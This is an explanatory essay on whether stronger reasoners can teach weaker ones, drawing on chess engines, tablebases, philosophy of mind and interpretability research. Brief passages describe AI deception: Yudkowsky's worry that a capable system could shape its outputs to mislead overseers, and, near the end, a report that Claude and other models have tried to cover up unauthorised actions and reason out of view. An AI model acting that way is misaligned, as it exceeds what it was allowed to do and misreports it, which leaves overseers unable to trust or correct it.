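# Can stronger reasoners teach weaker ones what they know? Evidence from experts, engines and models

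## What it means to teach across a capability gap

A capability gap is a lasting difference in how well two reasoners perform the same kind of task. A gap separates a chess coach from a beginner, and a much wider one separates a modern chess program from the coach. Teaching across a gap means that the stronger reasoner (the teacher) gives the weaker one (the learner) something the learner would not easily have found alone. People have long taught each other this way, but it is less clear what happens when the teacher is a machine that outperforms every human. Many people assume that such a machine could teach us little, because a mind far more capable than ours could not explain its reasons to us.

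If that is true, people can use a stronger system's answers without learning anything from them. They also can't judge its advice on the merits. They can only judge it by how earlier advice turned out, which helps little with a decision nobody has faced before. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, warned that algorithms approach problems so differently from people that they may be "uninterpretable, hard to learn from, or even dangerous for humans to follow".

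The question now bears on policy as well, because a proposed rule for AI laboratories depends on how well people can understand systems stronger than themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone.

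### Four things people call explaining

A simple chess ending shows how many things "explain" can mean. Letters name the columns, from a to h, and numbers name the rows, from 1 on White's side to 8 on Black's. White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e6. Black has only a king, on e7, directly in front of the pawn, and it is Black's turn. White will win if the pawn safely reaches e8 and becomes a queen, so Black is trying to stop it and draw. Black cannot take the pawn, because White's king guards it. The Black king can legally move only to d8, e8 or f8, and only the move straight back to e8 draws.

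If a teacher says "king to e8" and the learner plays it, the learner has copied an answer. The move is as good as if a grandmaster had found it, but the learner will need help again on the next turn.

A more careful learner might want a reason to believe the teacher. Chess databases called tablebases give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, and they list e8 as a draw and the other two moves as losses. A learner who looks this up has conviction, which means a belief held for good reason, even if they couldn't have found the move or can't explain why it works.

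It works because of whose turn it is. When two kings face each other with one square between them, the side that has to move must give way. From e8, Black's king can answer White's king on d6 by going to d8, or on f6 by going to f8. Either way, the kings face each other and White has to move. If White then pushes the pawn to e7, Black's king returns to e8 in front of it. White must either abandon the pawn or guard it from e6, which leaves Black with no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. If Black had started with d8 or f8, White's king would have stepped up opposite, and Black would have had to give way.

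A learner who can apply this reason to cases the teacher has not shown understands it. The next move can test this. After White's king goes to d6, Black's king is already on the last row, so a learner who memorised "straight back" can't follow that rule, while one who grasped the point about facing kings moves to d8 and avoids f8, which loses.

Finally, the teacher can set new endings without offering help, some with the pawn on another column and some in which the learner has the pawn. Transfer means that the learner now does better than before because of what the teacher gave. Showing this requires a baseline and preferably a comparison group, since learners also improve through practice alone.

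Transfer and understanding often occur together, but a learner can have one without the other. A player who has drilled several hundred such endings may handle new ones well and be unable to say why. Another may recite the reason perfectly and still go wrong with ten seconds left. Scores on new problems measure transfer fairly directly. Understanding is harder to establish, because a player can find the correct move in a new position either by knowing the reason for it or just because the position resembles an old one.

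### Capability gaps and information gaps

A capability gap is the difference in performance that remains when the learner can see everything the teacher can see. It is easily confused with an information gap, which is a difference in what the two can see. A plumber who has looked behind a wall knows where the leak is. The homeowner can learn this from a photograph, but will be no better at finding the next leak.

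In chess, the gap between players is one of capability alone, because both see the whole board. Medicine involves both kinds of gap, because the scan in a patient's file is information and the ability to read it is capability. Experimenters can create an information gap by hiding a text from one party, which makes it a convenient but imperfect stand-in for a capability gap. Someone who lacks a text can catch a false quotation once they are shown the text, but someone who cannot follow a proof gains nothing from a second copy of it.

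### Engines and language models

Two kinds of machine teacher matter most for the evidence. The first is the engine, a program that plays a board game. A typical chess engine uses tree search: it tries the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then works back from the ends of these branches to find the first move that leaves it best off against good play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side give some 800,000 lines of play, so the engine has to stop well short of the end of the game and estimate how good each position is. Today the estimate usually comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the training data.

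Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, used to compute a position's value from chess concepts that programmers had written in by hand, as its notes on version 12 describe. Version 16.1 removed that method and left the evaluation entirely to neural networks, according to its release notes. The program can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and it is stronger than any human even on old machines, according to Stockfish's account of version 18. The engine Leela is an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela searches more selectively than Stockfish, using a network to guide it towards promising moves. For version 19, Stockfish's developers trained their network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

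A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. According to Kaplan, the model first learns from a large body of text, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The main difference for teaching is that an engine gives a move, a number and a line of play, while a language model can give reasons in words. But the stated reason is also an output, and it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

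### How to measure a gap

Chess has the best-developed measure, the rating system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If *D* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's comes to 10^(D/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

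For a gap of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.649, and E is 1/1.649, or 0.61, which is a modest edge. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of AlphaZero with this gap when looking for ideas to teach grandmasters. For 400 points, the power of ten is exactly 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For 1,000 points, it is about 0.003, and E is 0.997, so the weaker player can expect one point in roughly 317 games.

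The official table of FIDE, the international chess federation, gives slightly different figures because it uses a different statistical curve. The stronger player's expected score is 0.60 for a gap of 75 points and 0.92 for a gap of 400. For any gap above 735 points the table gives 1.0, and at that distance game results barely show how large the gap is.

The gap between people and engines is hard to measure because ratings are comparable only among players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents. Magnus Carlsen leads the human list with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stefan Pohl, who runs long matches between engines, lists Stockfish 19 at 3905, but he fixed that number as a reference point. The 1,101-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings no longer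 correspond to human ones.

Handicap games give a more concrete picture. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which Leela started 31 games a rook down against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it played at blitz speed and its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The report estimates that in a long game, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. By that estimate, Carlsen should be the favourite with an extra knight.

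A gap in rating points always depends on the conditions of play, and thinking time changes it a good deal. In three-minute games with two extra seconds a move, Leela gave rook odds to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Leela Chess Zero estimates that, at these odds, humans play about 600 points better in long games than in blitz. In a later blitz challenge, Leela played without its queen against opponents who lacked only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the time limits offered, and that only one of them, the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

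A rating also does not describe how a player thinks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search, and found that the weaker versions did not choose the moves that weaker humans choose. The stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every skill level, including the beginners'. Two players with the same rating may therefore reach their decisions in different ways, and a teacher cannot become easier to follow merely by playing worse.

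Language models have no equally settled scale of capability. Laboratories track how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but Kaplan points out that this figure leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. A simpler approach is to give teacher and learner the same problems and compare their scores, though this measures the gap only on those problems.

### Five kinds of knowledge

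What a teacher can pass on probably depends on the kind of knowledge the teacher has, and five kinds are worth distinguishing.

A teacher can state some knowledge as a rule. For example, every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. A learner who remembers that sentence knows the rule as well as the teacher does. The point about facing kings can be stated almost as briefly.

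Other knowledge is a pattern, which examples convey better than words. Mushroom pickers learn to tell a chanterelle from its poisonous lookalikes by handling many of both with someone who knows them. A written description helps, but few people would rely on one alone to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

Another kind of knowledge is how to weigh many considerations together. Anyone who has rented several flats can list what matters, such as the rent, the journey to work, the light and the street noise. It is much harder to convey how much each one counts, especially because that depends on the others. Noise, for example, matters less if the bedroom faces the yard. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was a weighting that a programmer could read line by line. The network that replaced it also combines many features of a position into one value, but it does so using unlabelled numbers.

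Some results can only be found by long search. A school timetable without clashes may take weeks of trial and error. Anyone can check the finished timetable in an afternoon, but there may be no short explanation of why this arrangement works and others fail. The claim that no better timetable exists is harder to check, because it depends on ruling out every alternative.

Finally, practised skill comes only with repetition. A child can hear every correct instruction about riding a bicycle and still fall off. This kind of skill is mostly tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Patterns and weightings are often tacit too, so a teacher may fail to explain them even to an equal.

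Expertise mixes these. A chess master choosing a move may recognise a familiar pattern, search a few lines of play and weigh the resulting positions, all quickly because of years of practice. An explanation can teach one part of such a decision without teaching the rest.

### Three views of what can cross

One view is that if the gap is large enough, the learner cannot follow the teacher's reasons, however patient both of them are. A rival view is that a learner can cross any gap with enough time, because pen and paper let them work through even a very long argument one step at a time. A third view is that people may not need to follow a stronger system's reasons if they can reliably tell whether its answers are right, for instance by judging a debate in which two strong reasoners defend opposing answers.

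These views disagree on a few questions that evidence can address. One is whether good reasons always break down into steps small enough for the learner, and whether a learner who accepts every step then grasps the whole or has only been convinced of it. Another is how much time can make up for weaker ability. The Leela results show that extra minutes help the weaker side, but not whether extra years would let it find or follow everything the stronger side can. How well the weaker side can check the stronger side's answers depends largely on whether recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and on whether that remains true when the stronger side is trying to mislead. The stronger system may also know something the learner could use but have no way to put it into a form the learner can understand.

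## The case that a large enough gap defeats explanation

The view that some truths lie beyond a given kind of mind is much older than computers. One of its best-known modern defences is the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), which calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn argued that people are similarly unable to grasp how a brain gives rise to consciousness.

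In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) similarly argued that some decisions of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He thought explaining quantum physics to a deaf and mute four-year-old raised by wolves would probably be easier than explaining some of a superintelligence's decisions to the smartest human.

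Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check the plans of a much stronger mind. "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't", he wrote, so people can't foresee all its options or work out everything that would follow from the one it picks.

The case rests on four separate premises. If any one of them is true, some of the teacher's conclusions have no explanation that the learner could fully grasp.

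1. Some truths require concepts that the learner's mind cannot form.
2. Some reasons have more parts than the learner can hold in mind at once.
3. Any account short enough for the learner to follow leaves out something that mattered to the decision.
4. Some answers are right only because a search found that every alternative fails, and there is no further reason to give.

### Concepts a mind cannot form

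McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asked how people could discover it. He argued that people can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. If they study the brain instead, they find things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain why there is any experience at all. He thought inference would fail too, because scientists infer unseen properties to explain what they observe, and they can explain everything they observe in a brain without referring to consciousness or whatever produces it.

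McGinn's examples suggest that even a teacher who already knew the answer could not explain it to us. He cites John Locke's remark about trying to cure a man's blindness by talking to him, and adds that someone born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, just as people cannot grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. These concepts are not complicated, so breaking them into smaller steps would not help. McGinn also thought that a large increase in general intelligence would not solve the problem as long as our descendants still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

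If McGinn is right, explanation is strictly impossible in such cases. But the barrier has little to do with a gap in reasoning ability. A bat does not reason better than a person, and a far better reasoner than us might face the same barrier. McGinn left open whether any possible mind could solve the problem of consciousness.

It is also unclear how much useful knowledge lies behind barriers of this kind. A blind physicist lacks the experience of seeing red, but she can learn that red light has a longer wavelength than blue and use that fact to design an instrument. Extending McGinn's argument to medicine or engineering would require showing that some useful idea in those fields cannot be built from concepts people already have, and his paper does not attempt this. Even his main example is disputed. Arias Domínguez (2019) objected in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that the closure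 thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument. Demircioğlu argued in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking we cannot find the solution are incompatible with his claim that a natural one exists.

Yudkowsky applies the idea to AI. He thinks it very likely that the contents of a language model such as GPT-3 are too alien to translate well into human thought, even if researchers could read them. This is a prediction about particular systems, and it could be true of some of their concepts and false of others. Schut and colleagues' attempt to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero bears on the prediction more directly than any general argument can.

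### Too many parts, and too short a summary

Yampolskiy puts human short-term memory at about seven items and contrasts it with a machine that could hold a trillion. People get round this limit by writing things down. Hardly anyone can keep all the digits of a long multiplication in mind, but a child can work through it line by line on paper. Yampolskiy allows for this when he says that people could in theory follow a superintelligence "given infinite time", but he expects them to fail in practice.

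So a learner's limited memory mostly makes explanation slow. It is a bigger problem when the parts of an argument cannot be grouped into stages. The learner may then check every line and be convinced without understanding the argument, because nothing they have read helps them with the next case.

The argument about summaries is harder to answer. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. One naming only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but he considers it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

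Whether he is right depends on the applicant. Suppose the system simply adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. One applicant loses 60 points for low income and high debts, and the other 98 facts could add at most 40. Those two facts completely explain the refusal, because the application fails whatever the others are. For another applicant, each fact adds or subtracts one point, and 51 of them subtract. If any one of those 51 had been favourable, the total would have been zero and the bank would have lent the money. Only all 51 together guarantee the refusal, so a complete explanation must name them all. Nobody can tell from the number of inputs alone which kind of decision a system makes more often.

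Yampolskiy also offers a mathematical version of the argument, based on data compression. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as a string of binary digits. There are 2^*N* strings of length *N* but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty string. Any lossless method of compression must therefore leave some strings of length *N* unshortened, and it can shorten fewer than one in 512 of them by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that if an explanation is a shorter form of the decision with nothing relevant lost, some decisions have no explanation.

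The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which look like coin tosses. A system that predicts well has usually found regularities, and regularities make data compressible. The proof also doesn't establish that an explanation must preserve everything, and the first mortgage applicant shows why it need not. Yampolskiy replies that a system limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This is a real drawback, but its size will vary by task.

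He also argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given set of axioms. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions are unexplainable. But a machine using the same axioms cannot prove those statements either, so the limit applies to both teacher and learner and would exist even if there were no gap between them.

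### Wins that take more than 500 moves

The best concrete case for this view comes from chess tablebases, which are tables of exact results that a program builds by working backwards from checkmate. The program lists every way to place a given set of pieces, with either side to move, and marks each checkmate as a loss for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as lost if the side to move has legal moves but all of them lead to wins for the opponent. It repeats these two steps, recording how far each position is from mate, until it finds nothing new to mark. All remaining positions are draws. When a capture or promotion changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in a table it has already built.

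The only reason the table contains for playing a winning move is that the next position is closer to mate, and nothing in this procedure resembles a plan.

With few pieces on the board, players can often find their own reasons for the moves, but the longest wins grow quickly as pieces are added. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists the longest forced mate as 28 moves with three pieces (counting the kings), 43 with four, 127 with five, 262 with six and 549 with seven. In the 549-move win, White starts with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. The hard part begins after only six moves, when the pawn promotes to a knight instead of a queen.

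Haworth expected the trend to continue and gave a 90% probability that some eight-piece mate would take at least 1,000 moves. Nobody has found one, though the eight-piece tables are incomplete. The longest win found takes 584 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases* (2022), counting up to the point where White gives mate or reaches a smaller winning ending through a capture or promotion. The seven-piece record on the same count is 517. In a tournament, the defender could avoid losing most of these endings by claiming a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

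A chess plan normally divides a win into recognisable stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge and then cutting off its escape. Strong players see no such stages in the record wins. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer who played through some of the long six-piece wins, wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game the day before. The chess blogger Rocky64 wrote in *Eight-piece tablebases* that the solution to a 400-move win, then thought to be the longest with eight pieces, "defies human understanding and engine analysis". If engines that easily beat every grandmaster cannot analyse such a win either, the difficulty is not limited to humans.

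Tablebases also reveal a weakness in the argument from compression. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, which would take a person more than 13 million years to view at one per second. Even in an efficient format they fill 18.4 terabytes. Yet the rules of chess and a fairly short program are enough to regenerate every entry, so the tables can be compressed enormously without loss. This does not help a player, who would still have to do all the searching. In his survey of earlier research, Yampolskiy himself quotes a related point, that the standard measure of compressibility captures the amount of information but not how hard it is to understand.

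The record wins may still have stages that nobody has noticed, since failing to find a plan does not prove that none exists. Haworth describes these lines only as "the greatest challenge to explain in chess terms". They are also extreme cases, which researchers picked from trillions of positions because they take so long.

### What players recovered from the tables

The English grandmaster John Nunn (1993) described how players can use the tables to correct old endgame theory, explore positions interactively and discover general rules "of wide though not universal application". Some simple positions can be reduced to a form that a person might memorise. He gave a key role to mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would do worse if it had to move, such as the facing kings in the pawn ending. His three books on the tables, published between 1992 and 1995, cover more than twenty endings.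 In the last of them, he expected further explanations in human terms to follow.

Even the smallest chess endings are hard to capture in a complete set of rules. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, reviewed attempts to write down the theory of king and pawn against king, which has only about 82,000 distinct positions with White to move. In about three quarters of the positions that White wins with Black to move, White just has to run the pawn up the board. The rest require ideas such as the facing kings. Programmers added more and more rules, but there were still positions the rules didn't cover. Haworth and Velliste also mention a master-level player who missed a win in this ending. Players' rules are therefore a very useful summary of the table, but they leave out some of its information.

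Players have also used computer analysis to win harder endings. In 1851 the endgame writers Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a knight could draw against two bishops by taking up a defensive position. Tablebases proved that the bishops generally win, though capturing the knight can take 66 moves. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won when play resumed. *A Database as a Second*, which recounts the game, says that databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play. One win also cannot establish transfer, since nobody knows how Timman would have done without the analysis.

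In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to beat a tablebase with a queen against a rook. With perfect play, the side with the queen can capture the rook or give mate in at most 31 moves. Browne failed to win within fifty because the machine's defence was so unfamiliar. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, so he had learned enough to win, though his play was still far from perfect.

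These successes show that a teacher can pass on something valuable from a body of knowledge that has no complete short explanation. Yampolskiy's definition leaves little room for this, since it requires an explanation to be 100% accurate. The successes don't refute the argument from search, though, because nobody has explained the record wins.

### Checking a stronger mind's plans

Yudkowsky considers plans that people would have to approve before anyone carried them out. He argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. A stronger AI would use facts about the world that people don't know, so its plan would have effects they couldn't predict.

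This isn't true of every domain. Yampolskiy himself describes a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing a forced checkmate in twelve. Many players who would never have found the sacrifice could follow the demonstration, especially with a board and plenty of time. Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing for a plan in biology or politics, where the person checking it cannot list all the possible responses and may not know the relevant laws. Part of that problem is an information gap, which an honest teacher could narrow. But Yudkowsky does not assume honesty. He expects a sufficiently capable system to be able to choose its visible outputs to deceive people, in which case a clear explanation might be the most dangerous kind.

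He thinks the problem can be solved in principle. *AGI Ruin* opens by saying that people could solve the difficulties with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect them to get either.

### Apes, children and the thirteenth century

Much of this view's appeal comes from comparisons. McGinn notes that people can solve elementary arithmetic problems and armadillos cannot, and he sees no reason to assume that everything real is accessible to the human mind. This limited point seems right, because a brain could evolve without being able to understand everything.

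But several of the comparisons involve learners whose limits were temporary. McGinn likens people puzzling over consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to understand it. He also asks readers to imagine someone claiming that Cro-Magnon man could know everything. Cro-Magnons were early modern humans with brains about as large as ours, and they probably just lacked the knowledge that later generations accumulated. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who don't know the physics and so would not understand why the air comes out cold. That may be true if they see only the design, but a teacher could begin with the chill of wet skin in the wind, explain that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates, and work up to a machine that evaporates a liquid indoors and condenses it outside.

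Apes are a better example, since no amount of teaching has enabled one to understand atomic physics. However, apes also lack the language to receive a long explanation and the writing to keep track of it. If those are what matter, humans already have what apes lack, and a superintelligence may differ from us only in being faster and more advanced. This is roughly what defenders of universality believe. McGinn would answer that a blind man has language too, and that the ability to reason does not put every concept within reach. The comparison with apes cannot settle the matter, because humans are the only species known to have language and writing, and nobody has yet seen what a much stronger mind would fail to teach them.

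## The case that any gap can be crossed with enough time

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks people could come to understand anything a stronger mind understands. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied to him in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the reply.

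Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer. The hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory. People already make up for shortages of both with paper and machines, and Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. He rejects the idea that someone could have all the speed and memory they need and still be unable to grasp something. He regards it as just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable, and thinks it no better than believing in the Greek gods. He guesses that a true AI would also be a universal explainer. A person and a superintelligence could then understand the same things, although the superintelligence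 might do so far faster.

### What Turing proved

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that other machine. This is why one laptop can run a chess program, a spreadsheet and a weather model.

To apply the result to brains, Deutsch also needs the claim that such a machine can compute anything that any physical object can. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that this is a claim about physics, which follows from our best theories and could be wrong if they are. If it is right, aliens could have computers that are faster and have more memory than ours, but those computers could not compute anything ours cannot.

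Turing's proof assumes an endless tape and sets no limit on time. It also has no bearing on understanding. A home computer from the 1980s is universal in Turing's sense if someone keeps adding memory, but nobody expects it to understand quantum theory. Deutsch accepts that hardware is not enough. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (2022) that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its brain, neuron by neuron, to install the right program.

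So the ability to explain must come from software, and Turing's result cannot show that human software has no limits. Some of Deutsch's admirers miss this. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, for example, derives the idea that humans are universal explainers directly from the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

Deutsch supports this step with a comparison to the supernatural, which is weaker than the part about computers. Rees suggested only that human minds may be unable to find the explanation for the hidden parts of reality, not that there isn't one. Chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch answers that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have made a "jump to universality". The success of science fits that idea, but it fits equally well with the idea that humans can understand a great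 deal and still have a limit. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people could not check for such a limit by trying to think of something they can't think of.

### Working out one chess position by hand

A person could carry out a chess network's calculation with pencil and paper and still be far from understanding it. After its input layer, the main part of AlphaZero's network has 38 layers of the same shape. Each square of the board has 256 numbers, and every layer replaces each number with a weighted sum of all the numbers on that square and the squares touching it. Corner squares have three neighbours, other edge squares five and the rest eight, so pairing each square with itself and each of its neighbours gives 484 pairs. One layer therefore needs 484 × 256 × 256 multiplications, or about 32 million, and all 38 need about 1.2 billion.

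Suppose each multiplication takes ten seconds, including adding the result to a running total. A person working eight hours a day, every day, would need about 1,150 years to evaluate one position. Stockfish's network is much smaller because the program has to run it so often, and one evaluation might take only months. But both engines normally evaluate many thousands of positions before choosing a move.

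After the 1,150 years, the person would have an estimate of the game's result and a list showing how promising each legal move looked. They could be sure of every step, but they would not know why the top move was good, and might not even know that the numbers stood for a chess position. If the opponent then moved one pawn, they would have to start again, and the first calculation would not make the second any easier.

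Participants in the online discussion compare simulation by hand with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written instructions. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The chess example relies only on the weaker claim that a person can carry out a program correctly without understanding what it does. People can also understand something about a result without calculating it, as when they see that a million sevens multiplied together make an odd number without working out its 845,099 digits.

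Deutsch would probably agree with all of this. The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply to Sam Altman, in which he described science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, then criticising and testing them. He would presumably expect the person with the pencil to stop multiplying and wonder what the numbers were for. They might guess that some of the numbers tracked the king's safety, then move the king to see which ones changed.

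Researchers can do the same on a computer that runs the whole network in a fraction of a second. For this network, the computer already makes up the difference in speed and memory that Deutsch calls fixable, but researchers still can't say why the network prefers many of its moves. They lack good guesses, and the theory of computation can't be used to estimate how long it will take to come up with them.

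### Lifespan, memory and the will to learn

Deutsch admits that time is a limit. He told Patel that death restricts how many conversations two people can have, and that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10^30 round trips, and a computer checking a trillion every second would need about 140 billion years to check them all.

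Good software finds the shortest route through thirty cities almost at once, because it can rule out most routes without trying them. This supports Deutsch's case, since a good idea has replaced an impossible amount of work. But such an idea may not always exist, and nobody has found one that would let a player follow the 549-move chess win.

He argues that if somebody builds hardware that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He would offer a similar remedy for closed concepts of the kind McGinn describes. Someone born without the part of the brain that produces love, for example, could be given a device that sends the rest of the brain the signals the missing part would have sent.

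Patel doubted that memory and speed are so easy to expand, and for now the doubt seems justified. A faster computer speeds up the calculations but not the person's thinking. Rebuilding a learner's brain is also different from teaching. One participant in the online discussion accepts that a gradually enlarged version of himself could come to understand anything, but doubts that it could explain what it knew to him as he is now. He compares this to telling his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

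Patel also cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with serious brain defects. He thought the others lack the background the subject requires and may not want to acquire it. He said his friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, since poor literacy tends to go with low test scores and less demanding work.

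Even if Deutsch is right that people can cross any gap with enough time, some will never learn what they could have learned. A doctor who must decide this week whether to follow a machine's advice cannot use an explanation that takes ten years to absorb. Deutsch's view is also hard to test, because anyone can blame a failed lesson on too little time.

Deutsch's view is more plausible for a civilisation than for a single learner. Mathematicians took about two centuries to make calculus rigorous, and students now learn the main ideas in a year or two. Later generations learned faster because teachers had found quicker ways to explain the ideas, and a machine might be able to find some too.

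### Teaching people what only machines know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has spent several years on this possibility. In their AlphaZero study, Schut, Kim and colleagues picture what humans know (H) and what machines know (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M∩H, is shared knowledge, while H−M is what only humans know and M−H is what only machines know. They argue that most interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work inside, has tried to force machine knowledge into the overlap. They aim instead to find ideas in M−H and teach them to people.

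They do not expect to teach everything that makes a machine strong. Some of an engine's advantage is computing power, so they concentrate instead on new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. The circles also don't show how much of M−H people could ever learn, a question on which Deutsch and McGinn disagree. The study's results with four grandmasters suggest that people can learn at least some of it.

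*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a large language model (LLM) should teach people about itself. The paper calls a method "agentic" if the model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it, over a conversation of many turns, by working out what that person knows and finds confusing. It contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal parts.

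One of their imagined examples is a chess tutor that combines AlphaZero's skill with a language model's ability to talk. It infers from the conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces an idea that people have no word for, under a label such as "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range, where a learner can succeed only with guidance, the zone of proximal development.

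To measure success, Kim and colleagues also suggest showing the player new positions after the lesson and asking them to predict whether the machine would find the concept in each one. If the machine's answer is unavailable, researchers can check whether the player's rating goes up instead. The prediction test could give a misleading result, because a player might learn to spot the concept without knowing why it matters. Lessons are also hard to compare, because each one changes with the learner's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as cheap stand-ins for people during development, but a lesson that works on a model may not work on a person.

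Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment. The grandmaster study doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the players learned from fixed examples rather than in conversation with a tutor that adapted to them. A direct test would give one group of learners a tutor that tracked what each of them knew, and another group the same tutor without the tracking. Both groups would then solve new problems without help. If the first group did no better, that would cast doubt on the proposal's central idea.

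The proposal also assumes that the model can and will explain itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state. They also concede that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people. Among other things, they suggest that researchers alter a model's internal workings while questioning it and compare its account with the change they made. In 2025 they thought the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that researchers should use the time this gave them.

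### Reading the network instead

By the end of 2026 there was less reason to count on AI models to cooperate. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and other systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

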